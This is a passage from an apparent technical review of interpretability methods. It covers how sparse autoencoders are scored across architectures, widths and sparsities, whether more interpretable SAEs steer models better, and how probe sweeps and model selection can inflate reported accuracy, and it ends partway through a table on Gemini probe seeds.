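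A high curve does not guarantee a useful dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited width and an L0 of 1, which could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by keeping a separate latent for each. It would be a lookup table that explained nothing about how the model works. Principal component analysis, which re-expresses data along perpendicular directions, also reconstructs perfectly but fails in the opposite way, because nearly all of its components are active on every token.

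### Architecture

Among the 65,000-latent SAEs for Gemma, the designs differ clearly in loss recovered when L0 is below 100. BatchTopK comes first, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. When L0 is between 100 and 500, the first five are about equal, and only P-anneal and ReLU score lower. The newer designs therefore improve reconstruction mostly in very sparse SAEs.

Matryoshka ranks only fifth on loss recovered, but at L0s between 40 and 200 it has the best scores for absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues put its lead on absorption and SCR at 30 to 40%. Only three of the six target L0s are in that range, so at any one width the lead is based on about three Matryoshka SAEs. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka often has no lead.

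The nesting introduced in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* probably causes the weaker reconstruction, because the first latents cannot specialise in details and leave the rest to later ones. An experiment by Chanin supports this. He trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many smaller dictionaries the training code sampled at each step, from one to four. Reconstruction got worse with each increase for all three training seeds.

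ReLU SAEs do worst on loss recovered and trail the other designs on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP, but are comparable on unlearning. On sparse probing with one latent, the best SAEs in the suite are 65,000-latent ReLU SAEs with L0s above 200. This is a weak reason to choose them, because the sparse-probing scores all fall in a narrow range and a person would have to examine hundreds of active latents on each token. All the SAEs beat the 0.65 scored by a probe on single entries of the residual stream.

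Even two middling designs can rank differently depending on the metric. P-anneal consistently beats Gated on absorption but does worse on loss recovered. Someone choosing between them by the reconstruction curve alone would pick Gated and unknowingly accept more absorption.

### Width

Increasing the width from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved loss recovered and autointerp for every design. Absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues call Matryoshka the only architecture whose disentanglement improves with width, but in their detailed comparison of 16,000 and 65,000 latents, ReLU's SCR score also rose, from the lowest starting point of any design.

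One suspected reason that wider SAEs score lower on SCR is feature splitting. If a wide SAE has replaced one latent for gender with several narrower ones, an evaluator has to remove more latents to remove the concept. A simpler explanation is that SCR zeroes a fixed number of latents, which is a smaller share of a wide dictionary. Twenty latents are 0.5% of a 4,000-latent SAE but 0.03% of a 65,000-latent one.

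Karvonen and colleagues tested the simpler explanation by zeroing anywhere from 5 to 500 latents, and most designs still did worse at the larger width. But each comparison gave both widths the same number of latents, not the same share. Chanin's scores for two Gemma Scope SAEs allow a rough check:

| Latents zeroed | SCR, 16,000 latents | SCR, 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.215 | 0.114 |
| 20 | 0.363 | 0.263 |
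| 50 | 0.410 | 0.349 |
| 100 | 0.347 | 0.364 |

When the evaluator zeroes 20 latents in each SAE, the narrow one scores 0.10 higher. Zeroing 5 latents in the narrow SAE and 20 in the wide one removes the same share of each, and the wide SAE then scores higher, 0.263 to 0.215. The narrow SAE still scores higher, 0.410 to 0.364, when each is tested with the number of zeroed latents that gives its best score. Zeroing a fixed number of latents therefore seems to explain much of the decline but not all of it, at least for these two SAEs, which also differ in training data.

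In the same pair, the effect of width depends on the test. Increasing the width from 16,000 to 65,000 latents raises the autointerp score from 0.820 to 0.839 and the RAVEL score from 0.696 to 0.706. The score for sparse probing with one latent falls from 0.756 to 0.722 on SAEBench's original five datasets, but stays at 0.763 on the later version with 113 datasets.

The number of latents in a dictionary can also overstate how many it uses. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) gives results for three designs trained at a sparsity setting meant to produce an L0 of about 20:

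| Design | Width | Actual L0 | Latents active in the test | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 4,000 | 20 | 99.8% | 0.521 |
| TopK | 65,000 | 20 | 90.3% | 0.276 |
| JumpReLU | 4,000 | 19 | 62.2% | 0.579 |
| JumpReLU | 65,000 | 19 | 22.0% | 0.378 |
| ReLU | 4,000 | 44 | 74.8% | 0.728 |
| ReLU | 65,000 | 59 | 66.9% | 0.341 |

The wider SAE damages the model's predictions less in every design. But only about 14,000 latents in the wide JumpReLU SAE were active at all during the test, compared with about 59,000 in the wide TopK SAE, so the two used very different numbers of latents despite having equal width. Some of the inactive latents may activate too rarely to have shown up in the test text.

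Another problem with the ReLU rows is that the wide SAE uses 59 latents per token and the narrow one uses 44, so part of the wide SAE's better reconstruction comes from being less sparse.

Karvonen and colleagues show the effects of width in a plot that averages all the SAEs of one design and width with L0s between 40 and 200. TopK and its relatives contribute runs at 40, 80 and 160. A ReLU SAE with a target L0 of 20 may end up at 44 and be included, while one with a target of 160 may end up above 200 and be excluded, so L0 can confound a comparison between designs. Karvonen and colleagues say the plot is meant to show trends with width, not to rank architectures. The trend for a single design is more reliable than a comparison between designs, but only if its runs have similar L0s at each width. Their breakdown by L0 is better evidence both for trends with width and for comparisons between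 designs.

Karvonen and colleagues also scored the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which reach larger widths, from 16,000 to a million latents. Loss recovered and autointerp again improved with width, while absorption, SCR and TPP got worse. The widest of these SAEs also had the most training data, so it is less likely that wide SAEs in the main sweep did badly on absorption only because they had too little. Even in Gemma Scope, though, the data grew far more slowly than the number of latents.

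In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) found that wider SAEs have another drawback, lower feature sensitivity. To measure it, they gave a language model examples of text on which a latent was active, had the model write ten similar texts, and calculated the fraction on which the latent was active. Average sensitivity for Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 fell from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. It also fell as width increased in all seven SAEBench designs, including Matryoshka, when they compared SAEs with L0s close to 80.

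People compared the new texts with the originals and judged that 79% of the texts that failed to activate the latent were indistinguishable from real examples. They gave genuine examples the same rating 83% of the time, so poor writing by the language model explains few of the failures. Tian and colleagues had to exclude many latents, mainly rare ones and those that needed a long context. The excluded share rose from 51% in the dictionary with 65,000 latents to 79% in the one with a million, so the comparison covers a smaller part of the larger dictionary.

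These results help explain how autointerp can improve while absorption gets worse. A watermelon latent that misses half of all mentions of watermelons would rarely lose points on SAEBench's autointerp test, because the random passages seldom mention watermelons. Tian and colleagues found 1,347 latents in the million-latent SAE with autointerp scores of at least 0.9, and 82 of them were active on no more than half of the new texts.

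### Sparsity

Karvonen and colleagues found no L0 that was best on every metric. A low L0 often helps autointerp, while a high L0 improves loss recovered, RAVEL and TPP and reduces absorption. Sparse probing and SCR sometimes peak in between. The absorption result fits the earlier toy example, because having "short" absorb "starts with S" helps an SAE more when fewer latents can be active.

Dictionaries scored best on RAVEL and TPP at L0s above 400, well outside the 20 to 200 that researchers usually consider. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a low L0 forces several concepts into each active latent, which would make it harder to change one fact without changing others, but they did not test this directly.

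They recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, which is a judgement about which scores matter. They don't combine the eight scores into one number because the weights would be arbitrary. Someone who wants to read latents one at a time might reasonably choose a lower L0, and someone who wants to edit facts might choose a higher one. Finding out whether one L0 is correct regardless of purpose would require data with known features.

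Two smaller sweeps from 2026 broadly agree. *AudioSAE* (2026) tested every combination of two widths and five L0s from 25 to 200 at every layer of audio-processing models, and chose the smaller width with an L0 of 50. Its criteria included memory use and the number of inactive latents, so the matching L0 is weaker support than it appears.

*Less is Enough* (2026) used SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B to guide the writing of synthetic training data. Larger dictionaries and higher L0s reduced reconstruction error but changed performance on the final task only slightly. The gains from width levelled off between about 65,000 and 131,000 latents.

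### Training length

Karvonen and colleagues tested how long training needs to be by scoring 16,000-latent TopK and ReLU SAEs at 0, 5, 15, 50, 150 and 500 million tokens. Many scores made most of their gains by 50 million tokens and improved slowly afterwards. They warn that a small gain in score may still mean a large difference in quality, and that wider SAEs may need more training.

They did not repeat the test on 65,000-latent or Matryoshka SAEs. Chanin later trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, each with about 33,000 latents, for 1.5 billion tokens. Reconstruction, sparse probing, autointerp and the combined RAVEL score kept improving in all four. SCR and TPP often got worse, which is one reason he distrusts them. Fifty million tokens may be enough to reject a bad idea, but it is too little training for an SAE that people will use.

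Karvonen estimated that a short trial run, training six 16,000-latent SAEs at different sparsities on 200 million tokens of Gemma activations, costs about $1, and thought this was enough to test ideas such as BatchTopK or Matryoshka.

Training length also affects how to interpret the comparison of widths. All the SAEBench runs used the same number of tokens, but a 65,000-latent SAE does about 16 times as much computation per token as a 4,000-latent one. With the same total computation as the narrow SAE, the wide one would stop after about 31 million tokens, before most scores begin to level off. Its advantage in reconstruction might then shrink or disappear.

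With a large budget, the wide SAE's advantage would probably survive, because the narrow SAE would gain little from many more tokens. SAEBench has no equal-compute runs to test either prediction. The factor of 16 leaves out the compute used to run Gemma to produce the activations, which is the same for both SAEs. Including it would reduce the wide SAE's disadvantage in an equal-compute comparison.

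### Base model and layer

Reconstruction follows similar trends in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, but Karvonen and colleagues report substantially different patterns for the scores that depend on labelled concepts (SCR, TPP, sparse probing and absorption). For example, Matryoshka's advantage on SCR does not appear in Pythia.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model representing spelling, professions and demographics less well, which leaves less for any SAE to separate. This is plausible, but the two setups differ in more than model size. Layer 8 is two-thirds of the way through Pythia's 12 layers, while layer 12 is a little less than halfway through Gemma's 26. A Pythia activation has 768 entries and a Gemma activation has 2,304, so a dictionary of the same size is three times as large relative to a Pythia activation. The Pile was also Pythia's own training data. Two models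 are too few to separate these causes, and Karvonen and colleagues base their main conclusions on Gemma.

Some effects carry over from one model to another. In Gemma Scope, width has similar effects in the 2B and 9B models, and Tian and colleagues found that in both Gemma and Pythia, latents became less reliable as width increased.

Scores also depend on the layer. In Gemma Scope, sparse probing scores improve at later layers, while unlearning scores fall almost to zero at the last layer tested in each model, at every width. *Less is Enough* also reports a higher reconstruction loss at layer 8 of Llama than at layers 16 and 24. The main SAEBench results come from one layer of each model, so a design that scores best at layer 12 of Gemma might not do so elsewhere.

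Karvonen and colleagues tested a more drastic change of base model by training TopK SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy with random weights. The SAEs for the trained model did much better on sparse probing and SCR but only slightly better on autointerp. The SAEs for the random model scored higher on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues caution that TPP compares probes within one model, and probes for the random model start from a much lower accuracy, so TPP scores may not be comparable between models. The small gap in autointerp is harder to dismiss, and it means that a latent can be readable without reflecting anything the model has learned.

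### The Matryoshka result without SCR and TPP

Chanin advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP, because both fail basic checks of whether a score measures quality. Matryoshka won five tests, and without those two it still leads on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing.

The absorption result is the strongest of the three because the margin is large. Chanin did not audit this score, which he treats as a test for one specific fault. It also covers only the first letters of words. RAVEL did well in his audit, although SAEBench's version covers only cities and Nobel laureates. Sparse probing also did well, but the differences between designs are small.

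Dropping SCR weakens the claim that Matryoshka's advantage grows with width, because SCR is the metric on which Matryoshka actually improved. On absorption, Matryoshka gets slightly worse as it widens, and its lead grows only because the others get worse faster. Dropping SCR also removes the clearest example of a pattern that failed to transfer to Pythia, although the patterns for absorption and sparse probing differed there too.

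Artificial data provide independent evidence, with more seeds. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained five SAE designs on activations built from 16,384 known features, many of them arranged in hierarchies like "animal" and "dog", with five training seeds at each L0. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best despite their poor reconstruction, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about equally to each other. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to fit what the previous ones left over, had the best reconstruction but matched the true features poorly. These results support two of SAEBench's conclusions, that Matryoshka does better than its reconstruction suggests and that reconstruction is a poor guide to the other scores.

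*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found nearly the reverse. On its simplest artificial data set, where every feature is equally likely to be active, TopK recovered 99.9% of the true features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. When the features had unequal frequencies, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7% to 9%.

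The large gap between TopK and BatchTopK is surprising, because they differ only in whether the limit on active latents applies to each token or to a whole batch, and they are close together on SAEBench's reconstruction curve. Different training settings might explain it. The structure of the data could explain why Matryoshka did well in one study and badly in the other. Its nested dictionaries favour general features over specific ones, which should help when features form hierarchies and may not help when they are unrelated. If so, Matryoshka's value depends on how much of a language model's representation is hierarchical, which a score such as loss recovered cannot measure.

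## Do more interpretable dictionaries steer a model better?

On current evidence, more interpretable dictionaries steer a model slightly better. Steering means changing a model's activations while it generates text, so that its output moves towards a chosen concept. Readable latents ought to make good controls, because a person can look for the "baseball" latent and turn it up. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 90 SAEs in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*. SAEs with higher autointerp scores tended to steer a little better, but the link was clear only in the sparsest ones. It disappeared when Wang and colleagues steered with only the latents that most affected the model's next-token predictions.

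### How steering works and how AxBench scores it

To steer with a latent, an experimenter adds its direction v to the activation x at one layer:

x_steered = x + αmv

Here m is a scale such as the latent's highest recorded value, and α is the steering factor. In the earlier toy model, "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0). With m = 4 and α = 0.5, the activation (0, 3) becomes (2, 3).

The steering factor has to suit the latent. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, amplified a "hair" latent while a model continued the words "She saw a". A low factor changed nothing, a medium one made the model describe a girl whose hair was a mess, and a high one made it repeat the word "hair" over and over.

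The usual test of steering is AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AxBench*. The steered model responds to ordinary instructions, and another language model rates each response 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it includes the concept (C), whether it addresses the instruction (I) and whether it is fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

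If any rating is 0, the score is 0.

In one example from *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), Gemma 2 9B, with an "alcohol" latent turned up, correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave it 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so its score, the harmonic mean, is 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5. With a "China" latent turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. Its ratings were 2, 0 and 1, so it scored 0. An ordinary average would have given these responses 1.67 and 1, crediting the second for expressing the concept even though it didn't answer the question.

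For each concept, Wu and colleagues choose the best steering factor on five instructions and report the score on another five.

### The comparison of 90 SAEs

Wang and colleagues trained one SAE for every combination of three language models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B), five architectures (ReLU, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK) and six target L0s between 50 and 820. Each had about 16,000 latents and was trained on about 500 million tokens.

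They had a language model describe 1,000 latents from each SAE, and picked 100 of these at random. They then steered with each of the 100 towards its description, using AxBench's procedure with six steering factors. They averaged over the 100 latents to give each SAE one autointerp score and one steering score. Out of a possible 2, the steering scores were low, averaging 0.133 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.142 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.171 for Qwen.

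To compare the two rankings, Wang and colleagues used Kendall's τ, the rank correlation that Jiang and colleagues had applied to generalization measures. Here is an invented example with four SAEs:

| SAE | Autointerp score | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| D | 0.85 | 0.16 |

The more interpretable SAE steers better in four of the six pairs and worse in two (A–B and C–D), so τ = (4 − 2) / 6 ≈ 0.33. Wang and colleagues used τ_b, which corrects for ties. If A and B had the same steering score, their pair would count as neither agreement nor disagreement, the divisor would fall from 6 to √(6 × 5) ≈ 5.5, and τ_b would be (4 − 1) / 5.5 ≈ 0.55.

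For the 90 real SAEs, τ was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means that if someone picked two of the SAEs at random, the more interpretable one would steer better about 65% of the time. The link was strongest at low L0:

| Target L0 | τ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.87 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.00 to 0.63 |
| 160 | 0.18 | −0.25 to 0.55 |
| 320 | 0.18 | −0.16 to 0.52 |
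| 520 | −0.22 | −0.59 to 0.16 |
| 820 | −0.05 | −0.44 to 0.38 |

By architecture, τ was between 0.32 and 0.42 for four designs and −0.20 for Gated.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

An earlier preprint of the study, posted by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) under the same title, gave quite different intervals for these subgroups. At an L0 of 50, the interval ran from −0.37 to 0.37, which does not contain the estimate of 0.54. Wang and colleagues labelled these intervals "permutation-based". A permutation test shuffles the steering scores among the SAEs to find how large τ can get by chance when there is no link, whereas a confidence interval shows how much the estimate might change with a different sample of SAEs. The conference version gives proper confidence intervals, obtained by resampling. They are wide, and even those for L0s of 50 and 820 overlap, so the steady decline over six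 levels is better evidence than the gap between any two levels.

The 90 SAEs make 4,005 pairs, but these provide much less evidence than 4,005 independent pairs would. Each SAE belongs to 89 pairs, so one steering score that is off by chance can affect all 89. Treating the pairs as independent would give an interval of roughly 0.27 to 0.33, about a quarter as wide as the actual interval.

A more serious problem is that the subgroups mix language models. Each sparsity level has 15 SAEs, five from each language model, so 75 of its 105 pairs compare SAEs trained on different models. Within each architecture, 108 of the 153 pairs do. If Qwen's SAEs scored higher on both measures, these pairs would push τ up even if interpretability made no difference within any one model. Wang and colleagues also average the subgroup results into an "axis-controlled" τ of 0.25, modelled on the granulated Kendall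 coefficient. But that coefficient compares networks that differ in only one setting, while the SAEs in each of these subgroups share one setting and can differ in the other two.

Calculating τ separately for each language model avoids this problem. It was 0.22 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.31 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.46 for Qwen, so differences between the language models cannot explain all of the correlation.

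Sparsity might explain more of it. SAEs that better preserved the model's predictions had lower autointerp scores (τ = −0.433) and lower steering scores (τ = −0.243). Reconstruction usually improves as L0 rises, so this is the pattern to expect if a low L0 raises both autointerp and steering. A partial correlation estimates how much of the link would remain if reconstruction were equal:

(0.298 − 0.433 × 0.243) / √((1 − 0.433²)(1 − 0.243²)) ≈ 0.22

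This check is rough because reconstruction is only a proxy for sparsity. Comparing SAEs with the same target L0 is more direct. Those comparisons gave an average τ of 0.165, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.36, but the groups again mix language models. A cleaner test could use the sweep's 18 groups of five SAEs that share both a language model and a target L0 and differ only in architecture.

The two scores also depend on the same written descriptions. If a description is wrong, the judge will predict the latent's activity badly and will also fail to find the described concept in the steered text. Some of the link between the scores may therefore reflect the quality of the descriptions.

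Vague descriptions can have the opposite effect. One of the latents that Wang and colleagues give as examples of steering well but being hard to explain is described as "words related to actions or processes in various contexts", which would fit almost any sentence. Its steering score is 1.32, but its autointerp score is only 0.57, or eight correct answers out of 14. A judge would usually get ten by answering "inactive" every time.

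### What happens after selecting the strongest latents

Many latents barely affect the output, so Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with latents that have a larger effect. They gave the model a neutral opening ("From my experience,"), multiplied one latent's value by ten and measured the change in the model's confidence in its most likely next token, defined as the negative logarithm of that token's probability. If the probability rises from 0.20 to 0.60, this measure falls from 1.61 to 0.51, a change of −1.10. They ranked latents by the size of the change, tried subsets from the extremes of the ranking and kept the best-scoring subset for each SAE.

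Average steering scores roughly doubled, to 0.328 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.289 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.399 for Qwen. Wang and colleagues report a 52.52% improvement over an earlier selection method, Arad and colleagues' output score. That figure is the average difference, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over using all the latents. Wang and colleagues' steering scores are about 30% higher on average than those from the earlier method.

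After selection, the correlation (τ) between autointerp and steering scores was only 0.08 (interval −0.06 to 0.22), although it was 0.47 for TopK SAEs. The preprint reported −0.07, but that figure was the correlation between autointerp scores and the percentage gain in steering from selection. The same improvement is a smaller percentage gain for an SAE that starts with a higher score. An SAE that rises from 0.10 to 0.30 gains 200%, while one that rises from 0.20 to 0.40 gains 100% despite steering better after selection.

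Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant among the most effective latents. Their correlation compares the steering score of the selected latents with the average autointerp score of the original 100, so it does not test this conclusion directly. It shows only that an interpretable dictionary need not contain the individual latents that steer best.

Selection alone can also weaken a correlation, through range restriction. Keeping only cases with high values of a variable removes some of the variation that made the correlation visible. Suppose SAEs A and B each have 100 latents, and every latent has a steering score of either 0.3 or zero. If 60 latents score 0.3 in A and 30 do in B, A averages 0.18 and B averages 0.09. If the experimenter keeps only the ten strongest latents from each, both average 0.3, and the score no longer shows that A has twice as many latents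 that steer.

Noise is another likely reason. Some of the candidate subsets contained only one latent, and choosing the best-scoring subset favours lucky results. Average scores for each combination of language model and architecture ranged from 0.11 to 0.19 before selection and from 0.14 to 0.52 after it, whereas range restriction alone would have narrowed the spread. Some of the extra spread may be real, but random differences between small subsets would also add to it and hide a weak link with autointerp.

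A separate experiment gives better evidence about individual latents. Wang and colleagues steered with only the 10% of latents that had the highest autointerp scores. The average steering score was 35% lower than with all the latents for Gemma 2 2B and 19% lower for Gemma 2 9B, but 10% higher for Qwen. The most interpretable latents in the Gemma models therefore steered worse than average, even though more interpretable SAEs steered slightly better. A latent for the symbol "pi" had a perfect autointerp score and a steering score of zero.

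Someone choosing between very sparse SAEs who cannot test their steering could therefore use autointerp as a weak guide. But autointerp is a poor way to choose a latent, and the sweep does not show that making a dictionary more interpretable would improve its steering.

### Simple baselines and the dispute over AxBench

Even the better SAEs in this sweep may be weak steering tools. Wu and colleagues compared Gemma Scope SAEs with other methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B:

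| Method | How it steers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks the model to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of added weights on examples | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both detecting and steering | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Adds the average difference between activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| SAE | Adds the direction of the latent labelled with the concept | 0.165 |
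| Linear probe | Adds the direction of a trained classifier | 0.098 |

SAEs steered worse than prompting and the difference in means, but better than linear probes. Wu and colleagues also tested SAEs using the latent that best detected each concept in labelled examples. This raised the chance that the latent ranked a text with the concept above one without it from about 70% to 92%, but lowered the steering score from 0.165 to 0.157. The result fits Wang and colleagues' finding, because a latent that recognises a concept well may still be bad at making the model produce it.

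Arad and colleagues offer an explanation that distinguishes latents that mainly track the input from latents that mainly affect the output. Their output score measures how much turning up a latent raises the probability of the tokens its direction points towards. Few latents in Gemma 2 scored highly for both input and output. Input latents were common in the first half of the model and output latents in the last third, while middle layers scored low on both. Wang and colleagues' Gemma SAEs come from about halfway through, so the link between interpretability and steering might be different at a later layer.

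Later layers can be harder to steer, though. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the share of latents that needed more than the highest steering strength tested rose from 2.7% at layer 20 of a 9B model to 46% at layer 36.

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 215 Gemma Scope latents with reliable descriptions of both the input they respond to and their effect on the output. For 70.7% of them, the two descriptions differed in meaning. The meanings were usually related, as with a latent that responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu. A few had no clear connection, as with a latent that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms like "whilst". An autointerp score tests only the description of the input, so a latent can score perfectly even if its effect on the output has a different meaning.

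Arad and colleagues argue that AxBench made SAEs look worse than they are by using many latents that cannot steer. On Gemma 2 9B, they compared AxBench's published scores with their own rerun, before and after removing latents with output scores below 0.1:

| Layer | AxBench's SAE score | Rerun, all latents | Rerun, selected latents | AxBench's LoRA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 | 0.602 |
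| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.580 |

At layer 31, about three quarters of the improvement came from rerunning the test, before any selection. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain this part. Selection also removes concepts along with their latents, so the average after selection covers fewer concepts than the LoRA score, which covers all 500. The higher average doesn't help a user who needs one of the removed concepts.

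Liu and colleagues account for this by plotting the steering score against the share of concepts kept. On 500 concepts at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, selecting latents by descriptions of both input and output gave a 30.5% larger area under this curve than selecting by the output score, and a 23.2% improvement over no selection. If both percentages refer to the area, selecting by the output score did about 6% worse than no selection.

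Jørgensen and Hansen call their study a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They looked for latents in Gemma 2 9B that were active on Stack Exchange posts with a particular tag, such as "baseball", and used the tag as the latent's label. For several of the forums, steering came close to AxBench's LoRA score but scored below prompting. The concepts differed from AxBench's and were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. The method did not work well on Llama 3.1 8B.

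They also found cases where the judge seemed wrong. For example, a "Spain" latent made the model write a code comment in Spanish, and the judge gave it 0 for concept. Errors like this add noise to every steering score, including those in the 90-SAE comparison, and would tend to hide a real link between steering and interpretability.

Their results are more encouraging for interpretability than Wang and colleagues' test of the top 10%. Latents chosen for matching a human tag steered better than random ones, even without the output score and when both groups kept their original automatic labels. Matching a topic across whole posts may be a better sign that a latent is useful for steering than having predictable activity on short passages, since the activity of a latent for a single symbol can be predicted perfectly.

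Jørgensen and Hansen also found that SAEs with low and high L0s steered about equally well. They present this as contrary to Wang and colleagues' finding, but the two results are compatible. Wang and colleagues found that autointerp is a better predictor of steering among sparse SAEs, which can be true even if sparse SAEs are not better at steering.

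## What do sweeps show about probes?

Sweeps show that a probe's performance depends heavily on which tokens it uses, how it combines them and how many labels it is trained on. The random seed usually matters less. SAE latents are rarely a better input than raw activations. Probes take so little compute that a researcher can train hundreds, and reporting only the best one can easily overstate how well it works.

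### The choices in a probe study

The main choices in building a probe are the layer, the tokens to read, the type of classifier, the strength of regularisation (the penalty on large weights), the training data, and whether the input is raw activations or SAE latents. A probe either reads a single token position, usually the last, or pools several. Mean pooling averages over the tokens, max pooling keeps the highest value, and an attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The classifier can be a logistic regression or something more flexible, such as a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a small neural network with at least one hidden layer.

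Most of these studies score probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

Testing every combination of choices takes many runs, so researchers often tune in steps. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes tuning a probe on Llama 3.3 70B this way. The researchers fixed logistic regression and mean pooling, found the five best layers, compared classifiers and pooling methods at those layers, and then tried six strengths of regularisation. This saves a lot of compute, but it would miss a layer that works well only when the probe reads the last token.

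Regularisation is easy to neglect when training probes. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), better-tuned regularisation on uncompressed activations matched the apparent gain from compressing them before training. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) reports a sweep over layers, four pooling methods and three strengths of regularisation. The strongest regularisation worked best for all five models, so an even stronger one might have done better.

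### Probe capacity and control tasks

A flexible probe can score well by learning the task itself, with little help from the model's representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be tagged as a preposition. These tags follow no rule of grammar, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Their measure, selectivity, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

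| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Same MLP with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large MLP are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the MLP is far better at memorising random tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Dropout, the usual way to regularise a probe at the time, did not help, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

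Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise, which helps a probe guess their parts of speech.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that performance on a control task with random tags does not necessarily depend on the probe alone. A representation that makes each word easy to identify also makes the control task easier, so low selectivity can reflect the representation as well as the probe.

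A control task is most useful when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a state copied from a model's written reasoning will let the model solve a task. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by learning only a state's position. The researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model.

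### Picking the best of many probes

Suppose a researcher trains probes at each of a model's 26 layers with five penalties, 130 in all, and tests them on the same 300 examples. Suppose also that every probe has a true accuracy of 80%. The standard error of each measured accuracy is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 300) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 percentage points. The highest of 130 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.6 standard errors above the mean, and 2.6 × 2.3 ≈ 6. The winner would therefore score about 86%, even though it is no better than the other 129.

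Real probes share many of their errors, especially at neighbouring layers, and this reduces the inflation. If every pair of measured accuracies has a correlation of ρ, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 would halve it to about 3 points.

A separate validation set removes the inflation from the reported score. The researcher picks the best-scoring probe on 300 validation examples, where it scores about 86%, and then tests only that probe on 300 new examples. The luck that raised its validation score does not carry over to the new examples, so its test score averages 80%. That score still has a standard error of 2.3 points, and the chosen probe may not be the best one. The method removes the inflation only if the test set contains no near-copies of the validation examples and the researcher does not choose again after seeing the test result.

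Cross-validation needs the same precaution, because the selected probe's cross-validated score is inflated too. The code-security researchers kept related examples in the same fold, chose the best probe by cross-validation, and then scored it on a separate set of 152 examples.

Choosing probes by their test-set scores is especially misleading when one method gets more attempts than another. If all the probes were equally good, the best of five would gain about 2.7 points from luck, and the best of 130 would gain about 6. The method with 130 attempts would appear to lead by more than 3 points with no real advantage.

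### Seeds and architectures in the Gemini probes

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give a real example of the selection problem. They trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss, a weighted error rate that counts false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. These are the test losses for three of the designs:

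| Design | Median seed | Seed chosen on validation data | Best seed on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| Attention | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
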